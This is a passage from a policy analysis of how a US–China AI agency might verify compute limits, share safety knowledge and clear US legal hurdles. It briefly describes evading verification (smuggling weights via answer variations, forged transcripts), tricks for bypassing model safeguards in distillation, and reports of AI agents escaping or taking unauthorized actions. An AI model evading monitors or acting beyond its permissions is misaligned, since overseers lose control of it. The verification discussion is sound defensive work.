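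Neither government would have to trust a processor built by the other, because simple optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals to check. But nobody has built and tested the full device. An operator could also hide data in the small random variations of a chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the operator of a data center with 200,000 chips could, at worst, smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

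Functions built into the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, since a chip could sign a record of everything it ran, but they are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies, and that manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing the chips instead would be expensive, at about $120 billion for four million H100s.

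Protected re-running requires the most access to a developer's secrets. The developer first hands over hashes of its training transcript, so that it can't later change the transcript undetected. Inspectors then pick a few segments of the run, and an isolated computer repeats them with the real data and compares the results with the transcript. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed or failed. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic prevent the results from matching exactly, so inspectors must accept near matches. Researchers have already forged transcripts that passed early versions of this test.

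*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a similar mixture of hashes and near matches to let customers check a company that trains or runs models for them. A government would have far more money than such a company to spend on cheating. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot for re-running on a rack of H200s. It also says that another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field, so the published failures will be more informative than Amodo's optimism.

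### Back doors, Huawei and stolen weights

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for exported chips to report their location, and claimed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

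The accusation may have been partly a bargaining move, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Some would also make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a digital permit. If Washington alone issued the permits, it could shut down Chinese data centers during a dispute over Taiwan.

Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the inspected country's own designated chips issue the permits while inspectors watch them. The United States would see every permit that China issued but couldn't refuse one. This would remove the most obvious threat, though Beijing would still have to believe that an American chip contained nothing else.

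As Chinese companies move to Huawei's chips, American inspectors will have the same problem, because they would be relying on records from hardware designed by a company that Washington has restricted since 2019. A registry that began at TSMC in Taiwan would also miss chips made in China, so Beijing would have to admit monitors to the factories of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Re-running would become harder too, because the inspectors would need either Huawei chips in their isolated computer or a version of the developer's code converted for chips they trusted. Imitating an AI chip in software is too slow for anything but tiny samples. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

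External sensors and network devices avoid much of this trouble because they don't depend on the chip reporting accurately. This makes them the most promising basis for a US–Chinese system, even though they provide less precise information.

The Americans would worry most about model weights. A closed model is valuable because competitors can't copy it, and protected re-running requires loading its weights onto a computer that both governments trust. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the building. To check an American company, China would supply and operate the computers, while American guards controlled the doors, the cables and all outgoing data. A Chinese computer could be rigged to record the weights, but it couldn't easily send them anywhere. The American think tank IFP wants the US government to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government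 facility, which would be a sensible step before any such visit.

Chinese companies that already publish their weights have less to lose from re-running. They may worry more about a registry, which could show where their chips came from, or a site visit, which could show who else uses the building. Because identical rules would not expose both sides equally, negotiators would have to trade one kind of access for another.

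### Chinese secrecy and foreign inspectors

China's secrecy laws would make ordinary cooperation with inspectors risky for a company. The State Secrets Law, which Beijing revised in 2024, covers a broad range of economic and technological information and now has rules on "work secrets" that officials consider sensitive but haven't classified. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government permission. A manager who showed an inspector a list of chips could not be sure which rules applied.

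These laws restrain companies and employees much more than they restrain Beijing, which can grant permission or change them. It has done so under pressure. For years China refused to let American regulators examine the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges, and in 2022 China let the regulators see the records in Hong Kong. An AI agency might similarly do its most sensitive work outside the mainland.

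The laws are a bigger obstacle to checks that depend on people. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying by each government. These need little new technology, and it is hard to hide a large training run from everyone who works on it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 named 287 contributors. But a Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden data center might be prosecuted for espionage, and a promise of anonymity would reassure few people. The United States would probably learn less from these programs in China than China would learn from them in the United States.

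Beijing also has a strategic objection to openness, which it has often raised about nuclear weapons. China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and its officials argue that the stronger powers should disarm first. Secrecy about numbers and locations helps a small arsenal survive a first strike. A country with fewer AI chips could make the same argument, especially if its rival had discussed sabotaging data centers, because a complete registry would give that rival a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out, but each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack.

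Still, China has accepted hundreds of international inspections of its chemical plants and other sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In negotiations over the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it wanted on-site inspections to be hard to approve and opposed using other countries' spying to justify them. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but not ratified it. Beijing would probably ask for a similar vote before a surprise inspection of a data center.

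### How nuclear powers have inspected one another

The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige its five recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections. All five have volunteered some civilian sites, originally to answer complaints from countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would burden only their industries. Each nuclear power chooses which sites to offer and can withdraw them, and the agency inspects only a few. The agency has inspected sites in China, including a power reactor and an enrichment plant, under an agreement that took effect in 1989.

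The United States and China could each begin by listing commercial data centers for inspection. Beijing would find that easy to accept, and inspectors would get some practice. But a government could leave out any site where it planned to break the rules, so the visits would not show whether it was complying with a limit on training.

Washington and Moscow checked each other much more closely once they had agreed to limit their own weapons. Their 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They monitored what left the gates but did not tour the production lines. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid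 the warheads' design.

Verification of AI could borrow both ideas. A network device at the edge of a data center is much like a guard at the Votkinsk gate, and a hash is somewhat like the cover on a warhead, since it lets inspectors confirm that something is there without seeing its design. The comparison is less helpful for monitoring use. A long-range missile has one purpose, but the same chips can serve a hospital in the morning and carry out a forbidden run at night, so AI inspectors would have to watch all the time.

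The American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so each side revealed about as much as it learned. Even good inspections depended on politics. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Which rules inspectors could check now

With existing methods, and the host's consent where they need to enter, the two governments could check a few things fairly well:

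- whether either country is building very large data centers
- how many chips a declared site contains
- whether a named site has switched its machines off
- how an open-weight model performs on safety tests, since anyone can repeat them

A complete pause at a few named sites is easier to verify than a rule that lets those sites keep working under a limit. Inspectors can't yet confirm that a working data center does only permitted work, or that a declared run used the data and methods its developer reported. Baker and colleagues expect that technical checks can be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. Verifying a limit of 10^26 operations looks like a realistic goal for those engineers, because exceeding it requires so many chips.

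Much lower limits look unrealistic for now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a cap of 10^24 operations, which 1,000 untracked H100s could exceed in a month. The draft's ban on dangerous research would be even harder to check, since a few people with a small computer can test an idea.

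Some American critics think better sensors wouldn't solve the main problem, which is enforcement. NIPP (2026), a paper from a US defense think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to prevent others from enforcing them. An inspector's report can't compel Beijing to do anything, but Washington can use it to decide when to stop restraining its own companies, and that threat doesn't depend on a court or a vote. Washington would need the warning early enough to act on it, so continuous monitoring matters more than an annual visit for a limit on training.

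### Whether Chinese engineers must help design the system

American satellites work without Chinese help, and so would a registry of chips made in Taiwan. A device installed in a Chinese data center would need China's cooperation, and a device that can watch a network might also spy on it or shut it down. Baker and colleagues propose that both governments use the same simple, open design, oversee its manufacture, and take apart a random sample of the devices. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would need parts from each side. Chinese engineers could inspect an American design after it was finished, but if they found a flaw, the work would have to start again. Beijing is much more likely to trust a system that its own engineers have tested for weaknesses since the design work began.

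The same was true of a nuclear treaty with a numerical limit. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons underground above 150 kilotons. American officials later accused Moscow of cheating, but scientists disagreed about how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic waves that had passed through Soviet rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring their instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty took effect in 1990 with much stronger inspection provisions.

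This supports bringing in Chinese engineers early, but it doesn't show that China's diplomats must help write the charter. The 1988 experiment came 14 years after the two governments signed the treaty, and engineers could also start years before anyone signs one. Allied governments could invite Chinese laboratories to test prototypes now and leave the question of membership open.

Verification has some support in both countries. IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, describes 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on American models that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded. The demand for proof therefore applies to American companies too. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would rather limit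 the talks to exchanging technical practices and avoid anything that resembles arms control. A joint sensor test could fit within that limit, provided nobody presented it as the first step of a treaty.

Suspicion could still end the work. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories cooperated on ways to secure and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. The program collapsed the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapons designs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes today's AI talks as vulnerable to similar concerns about access and security.

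The first experiment should therefore contain nothing worth stealing. Each country could set up one rack of older chips and run a small public model on it. The host country's engineers would sometimes hide a training run among the ordinary work, and visiting engineers from the other country would try to catch it with sensors that both teams had taken apart beforehand. The visitors would then publish how often they missed a hidden run.

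## Whether sharing safety knowledge would help China more than the United States

A sensor test on old chips would reveal no valuable secrets to either country. But an agency would eventually handle more valuable knowledge, such as how an AI agent escaped or which training methods keep a model obedient. Chinese developers trail American ones by about six months, so they may have more to learn from an exchange. An American official could agree that sharing would make both countries safer and still object that China would gain more.

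### When a gain looks like a loss

Political scientists call this objection a concern for relative gains. Its best-known statement is Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Grieco argued that states have no government above them to protect them, so each must worry that a partner will use its gains against it later. A state may therefore refuse an agreement that benefits it if the partner benefits more. He put the idea in a formula, given here in simpler symbols:

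U = V − k(W − V)

A state that minds its rival gaining more may value an agreement at less than its own gain. Suppose an exchange of safety knowledge is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China, a gap of 3. If the United States subtracts half the gap from its own gain, the agreement is still worth 0.5 to it, and it accepts. If it subtracts the whole gap, the agreement is worth −1, and it refuses. Cooperation fails once it subtracts more than two-thirds of the gap.

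In the formula with k = 1, sharing one less unit with China raises U from −1 to 0, while getting one more unit from China raises it from −1 to 1. This suggests that an American negotiator who worries about the gap should ask for more before offering less.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, objected that Grieco ignores what happens without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it. The same applies if AI accidents threaten both countries. Suppose accidents would leave each country at −4 without the exchange, while the exchange would still leave the United States at 2 and China at 5. With k = 1, the United States still values the exchange at −1, but it values refusing at −4. It should accept unless k is above 2.

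A state's concern for relative gains, k, is not a fixed part of its character. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced this concern to the constraints that states face. In his model, a gap in gains matters when a rival could use its advantage to attack successfully with acceptable losses. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes that one has to explain this concern rather than assume it.

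On this view, k should vary with the knowledge shared. A better filter for bioweapon requests would be of little use to China against the United States, but China could put a method that makes agents follow complicated orders into a military system. The general level of k in Washington is probably high now. According to HeadTopics, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

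Adding members might ease the concern about relative gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that this concern is strongest between two states and shrinks as others join, because a state that falls behind one partner can keep level with the rest. If China gains 5 in a ten-member agency and every other member gains 2, the United States' nine partners gain 2.33 on average. With k = 1, the United States subtracts the full gap between that average and its own gain, so it values the exchange at about 1.67, compared with −1 when China is its only partner.

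Washington minds falling behind China more than falling behind Kenya, which weakens this argument for a large agency over a bilateral core. If China counts for 80 percent of the comparison, U drops to −0.4 and Washington refuses again. In a 1993 debate with Snidal and Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. But Snidal had already allowed that relative gains may still matter when a few states are central, and only two states are central to frontier AI.

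### Which knowledge is sensitive

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways in which joint safety research could backfire:

- It advances AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It helps the rival's capabilities more than the leader's.
- It reveals secrets about other sensitive technology.
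- It gives someone an opportunity for sabotage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then compare four areas of research. Verification and shared protocols seem easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying the other two. A protocol is a written procedure, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting weights. Writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know. Similarly, a method for verifying how much computing a training run used does nothing to improve the model.

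Evaluations are riskier because the test can be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, testers must know what a correct answer looks like. To estimate whether AI could shut down a country's power supply, they need to know where the grid is weak.

One can ask the same questions about alignment techniques and about interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, though Bucknall and colleagues don't grade either. The ratings below are rough.

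| Knowledge | Would it raise capability? | Would it expose weaknesses? | Safest part to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Slightly | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw | Warning signs at once, the method of attack later |
| Test methods | Somewhat, since developers can train toward a test | Yes, for questions about weapons | Procedures and scoring rules |
| Security practices | Hardly | Yes, for one company's actual defenses | General standards |
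| Alignment techniques | Often | Rarely | Methods already in print |
| Interpretability tools | Possibly a lot | Yes, if they show how to switch off safeguards | Tools tried out on open-weight models |

Alignment techniques are the hardest kind of safety knowledge to justify sharing freely. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. The method made chatbots better behaved and also much more useful. A Chinese company that received an improved version of it would have a better product as well as a safer one.

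American intelligence agencies may prefer Chinese laboratories to stay easy to break into, but weak security also helps criminals steal unreleased Chinese models. Both governments say they want to keep such models away from criminals, so sharing general advice on protecting model weights would probably be worthwhile.

Chinese and American researchers already share much safety knowledge through scientific papers. In 2017, Chinese researchers overtook British ones as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety, and they stayed ahead for the rest of the period that Bucknall and colleagues studied. An agency would therefore mainly add knowledge that companies and governments don't publish, and the concern that sharing would help China more than the United States applies only to that knowledge.

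### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States made a similar decision about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied bases. Washington also wanted Moscow to control its weapons better, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech that December. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

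The United States did not give the Soviet Union the codes for its nuclear warhead locks, their detailed engineering, or the way they connected to the inside of a warhead. That information would have taught Soviet engineers how American warheads worked and perhaps how to defeat the locks. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing such secrets. Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the warhead's design. When China sought help with the technology in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because it feared that the Chinese would learn too much about American weapons.

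Similarly, AI companies could often explain a safety idea without revealing the engineering behind it. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, an American official could have advised Chinese developers to keep logs that an agent can't falsify, without describing how OpenAI monitors its systems. The later refusal is also a reason to start early, because safety methods may become harder to explain separately from the models as developers build them in.

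The comparison fails for some alignment techniques, because a lock made a Soviet bomb safer without making it any more powerful.

### The accusations of copying

Many American officials believe that China already takes far more than an agency would offer. They object to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had set up 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web.

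The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly Chinese actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricks for getting past models' safeguards. He conceded that the copies don't fully match the originals but said they cost much less to develop (The Signal, *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology*, 2026). The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to authorize sanctions on those responsible (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026).

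In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable. Kratsios said that ordinary distillation plays a "vital role" in open innovation but that he objected to large-scale covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

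China's commerce ministry called the U.S. accusations groundless. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that Washington wanted a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry threatened countermeasures but said China was still willing to hold the planned dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The foreign ministry's Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). In July the commerce ministry had pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups opposed a ban on Chinese open models (Curierul Național, *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor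 de IA*). An article from Fudan University treats the dispute as a new round of technology controls.

Anthropic's figures are the most specific evidence, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. If its attribution is right, the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which looks like organized collection. The figures don't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from those exchanges. China's reply about double standards is only partly convincing, because companies that publish their weights usually permit others to build on them, while the Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts to get around a ban.

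The dispute doesn't seem to have stopped Washington from considering a safety exchange. Bessent's plan to exchange good testing practices came two months after the advisory. Liu Chong, the Chinese scholar who wants common definitions of dangerous AI behavior, says neither country would have to hand over model parameters.

That assurance does not address the American complaint about distillation, which needs only a model's answers. If the governments exchanged full transcripts of their tests, those could become training data. A report with 1,000 answers would be small next to the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, but those answers might be unusually valuable. Governments could avoid the problem by exchanging procedures, scores and a few harmless examples. Bessent's wording fits this approach, because good practice is closer to a protocol than to a set of test questions.

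### What withholding would cost

A Chinese laboratory that doesn't know how OpenAI's agents escaped may let its own agents escape the same way, and they could attack an American hospital. Distillation increases this risk because a model trained on another model's answers may acquire its hacking skills without the original developer's safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method for containing AI agents would cut the chance of a serious Chinese accident this year from 4 to 3 percent, and that such an accident would cost the United States $200 billion. Sharing the method would then be worth $2 billion to Americans on average, even if China gave nothing in return. Washington should share it unless it thinks that improving Chinese capabilities would cost the United States more than that.

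Sharing safety knowledge might help China more than the United States. Bucknall and colleagues note that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment, so a Chinese company might use a shared method to release a powerful agent that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. The company might also ignore what was shared. Methods for training models to refuse requests had been public for years when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which still didn't refuse to help with software attacks. Sharing therefore does the most good where Chinese developers lack knowledge, and little where they are just unwilling to pay for safety measures they already know about.

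Chips or market access would be better rewards for China's joining than containment methods. If allied founders withheld those methods while Beijing decided whether to join, Americans would be exposed to accidents that the methods could help prevent.

### Designs for limited sharing

The simplest design is for the agency to share safety knowledge only by publishing it. Experts from 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked this way on an interim scientific report about the safety of advanced AI, published in May 2024. Publication gives no member a private advantage, and China could read the results without joining. But criminals could read them too, so the agency would have to leave out unfixed flaws and the most dangerous test questions.

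A separate technical body could handle sensitive test material. American and Chinese laboratories would each give it 200 sealed questions about pathogens, and its own engineers would put all 400 to a model inside the developer's building. Each government would learn the score but not the other side's questions, so China could be a founding member with a full vote without seeing the American tests. However, the body would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its engineers would come from the two countries most interested in its secrets. A score alone would also give developers little help in improving a model that fails.

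The IAEA had to protect this kind of knowledge when Libya, which had drawings of a warhead, gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The agency sealed the drawings and relied on experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons. An AI agency could likewise give the pathogen questions only to specialists whose governments already trusted them with such knowledge.

With graded access, how much a member learns depends on the subject and the time. After an agent escapes, every member might get the network addresses and warning signs within an hour. Engineers at the affected companies would get the method of attack, and other members would receive it once the flaw was fixed. Graded access suits incident reports particularly well because most of them become less sensitive after a repair. The two governments could trade test methods in small batches, each releasing its next batch only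 after the other had sent something useful. A government that stopped contributing would gain one extra batch at most.

Beijing would object if access were graded by country and China received a lower grade. The same rules should therefore apply to American and Chinese engineers. Access should depend on the subject, how well a member protects what it receives, and whether it contributes. China would probably accept these rules more readily if it had helped write them.

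China might demand alignment techniques in return for joining as a founder. The United States could refuse and still let China vote on budgets, reporting deadlines and test standards, since voting rights need not include access to other members' secrets. The founders would have to write this limit clearly into the charter, or the two governments would argue about it after the first serious accident, when they most needed to exchange information.

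## Legal and political obstacles in the United States

An American president can negotiate with any government, but Congress controls the money and most of the laws an international AI agency would depend on. A president could set up the modest parts of an agency with China almost alone, though inspections and limits on AI development would need new legislation. The China bills closest to passing in late 2026 would restrict trade with China rather than cooperation with it.

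### Three ways to join

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats will have 56 seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a treaty that every Democrat supported would still need 11 Republicans. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) notes that other kinds of international agreement don't need this two-thirds consent.

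The second route is a congressional-executive agreement, which both chambers approve by ordinary majorities. ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* says the prevailing view is that presidents may use one wherever they could use a treaty, although some senators have insisted on treaties for important agreements. The United States joined the World Health Organization this way in 1948. Opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a bill until 60 senators vote to end debate, so joining an AI agency this way would take four Republican votes.

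A president can also sign a sole executive agreement, without a vote in either chamber. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains that the validity of such an agreement depends on its subject. The legal basis is strongest where the Constitution gives the president clear and exclusive authority, as it does over communication with foreign governments. The Kennedy administration agreed on the hotline to Moscow in 1963 without asking the Senate.

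Presidents now use executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Cato Institute (2026) quotes three legal scholars who found that most of the consequential agreements made by three recent administrations were non-binding. The State Department must now report both kinds of agreement to Congress the month after they become final and explain the legal authority for each. A president could therefore start an incident line with Beijing without a congressional vote, but couldn't legally keep a significant written agreement about it from Congress for long.

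### Which functions each route could support

An agreement with another government doesn't by itself oblige OpenAI to do anything. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that if a treaty needs legislation before American courts can enforce it, the president can't make it enforceable on his own authority. For inspection or limits on training, Congress would have to approve the agreement and write the duties into American law, though it could do both in one bill.

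The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what Congress may demand in return for approving an AI treaty. A Republican Senate approved the convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. The implementing law, passed in 1998, requires the owner's consent or a warrant before inspectors enter a private site. It also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI law with the same exceptions would let the United States keep inspectors out of the data centers that China most wanted to see, and China would surely ask for the same right.

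Limits on development would also be hard to enforce because the federal government has no general power to stop a training run. The AI Kill Switch Act would come close to creating one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. But it excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents that occur during structured tests. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

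The table gives the least demanding route that could plausibly support each function.

| Function | Least demanding route | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Non-binding arrangement | Money, if existing budgets are too small |
| Technical standards | Non-binding arrangement | A law, to make the standards binding on companies |
| Incident notification | Executive agreement | A federal duty on developers to report |
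| Inspection | Approval by both chambers | Rights of entry, warrants and protection for trade secrets |
| Limits on development | Approval by both chambers, or a treaty | Power to stop a training run, with penalties |

If the limits covered military systems, a 1961 law would bar the government from accepting any militarily significant limits on American armaments except through a treaty or further legislation. President Nixon used legislation in 1972, when both chambers of Congress approved a five-year freeze on long-range missile launchers. Senators also demanded that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers, an early case of Congress writing concern about relative gains into law.

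### How easily a successor could undo it

A president can end an executive order or non-binding arrangement in a day. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Even a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate may not last, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. The Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992, and Trump ordered the United States out of it in January 2026 without asking the Senate. Senators sued President Carter when he ended the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing Beijing. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty, and presidents since then have assumed that they have it.

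Congress can try to make leaving harder. The 1948 resolution on the World Health Organization required a year's notice, so the withdrawal Trump ordered on the first day of his second term took effect only in January 2026. A defense law of December 2023 goes further and forbids any president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on it. Founders who wanted a dependable American member would benefit from asking for a similar clause, although Congress would be more reluctant to bind a president to an agency that included China.

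Domestic law is more durable than membership in the agency. If Congress required developers to report accidents and admit inspectors, those duties would remain until Congress repealed them, even if a president withdrew the United States from the agency.

### Three kinds of law already in force

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American engineer shows controlled technical data to a Chinese colleague in Washington, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even though the data never leaves the country. The rule doesn't cover published information or the results of research that scientists intend to publish, and it applies only to technology on the control lists or to restricted recipients. Most conversations about testing a chatbot would therefore be legal, but a discussion of how to build a monitoring device into an advanced chip might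 need a license.

An agency with Chinese staff would run into this rule constantly, but the Commerce Department could solve much of the problem without Congress. Its regulations already make an exception for items sent to the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections. Since 2020 Commerce has also let American companies share some technology with Huawei when they write international standards together.

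The Wolf Amendment works through money. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia, put it into a spending law in 2011, and Congress has kept renewing it. NASA, the White House science office and, in later versions, the National Space Council may not spend money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at its sites. There are two main ways around the ban:

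- Congress can specifically authorize an activity.
- The agency can certify, 30 days in advance and after consulting the FBI, that the activity risks no transfer of sensitive technology and involves no official whom the United States has linked to human rights violations. NASA used this exception in 2023 so that American scientists could apply to study Chinese moon samples.

The annual law that contains the amendment also funds the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, the center that tests AI models. Congress could extend the ban to CAISI by adding its name. This would block an exchange of test methods with a Chinese laboratory, but it would have little effect on a conference of thirty countries, because the ban covers only bilateral work. It might not stop the president's envoys either. In 2011 the White House science office held talks with Chinese officials despite the ban. Justice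 Department lawyers argued that Congress couldn't forbid such diplomacy, while Congress's auditors called the spending illegal. Bessent could therefore probably keep talking to He Lifeng under such a clause, but the engineers they needed might be barred from taking part.

The third kind of law concerns Palestine. A 1990 law cuts off American money to the UN or any of its specialized agencies that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. A 1994 law does the same for UN-affiliated bodies that grant full membership to any group without the "internationally recognized attributes of statehood". Neither law lets the president waive the cutoff. When UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the United States had to stop paying its share of the agency's budget, about 22 percent, and two years later the United States lost its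 vote. Congress allowed a waiver for UNESCO in 2022, and the United States rejoined in 2023, partly because officials worried that China was influencing UNESCO's work on AI. Trump has since announced that the United States will leave again at the end of 2026.

China has recognized Palestine since 1988. If the agency belonged to the UN system, as Beijing would prefer, and admitted Palestine, US law would automatically stop American payments to it. The founders could avoid this by setting up the agency outside the UN. Beijing might object, but that would be odd because China hosts WAICO, which it also set up outside the UN.

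### The bills closest to passing

Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach other measures to it. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared three chip bills for the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but neither chamber had yet passed that version.

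- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that makes it permanent. The bill also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
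- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then apply American controls to foreign companies.

None of them forbids talking to China about AI, but they would change what a president could offer. The administration can now relax some export controls by changing a regulation. Once a ban is in law, the president can promise only to ask Congress to lift it.

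Past experience suggests that such bans last. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He says foreign companies then began to sell satellites with no American parts. Congress didn't allow looser rules until 2013, and it still kept the ban on sales to China. He opposes the chip bills because he expects them to help Chinese chipmakers the way the satellite rules helped foreign satellite companies.

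The other two bills could affect an agency in less obvious ways. Location tracking would give governments part of the chip registry that inspectors need, though Beijing has already treated calls for such tracking as evidence of back doors. The Match Act would pressure the Netherlands and Japan, which Washington would want as founders of an allied agency.

In September, however, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley proposed a bill that would direct the administration to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with China and set up a hotline, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The bill would also remove legal barriers to narrow technical talks and authorize $100 million for CAISI. Participants could not share company secrets, sensitive security information or anything that would help a rival copy a model. A cautious agency might adopt similar limits. The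 bill would give American engineers legal protection that the current talks lack, but it couldn't make an unwilling president negotiate seriously, because the president conducts diplomacy.

### What the administration opposes

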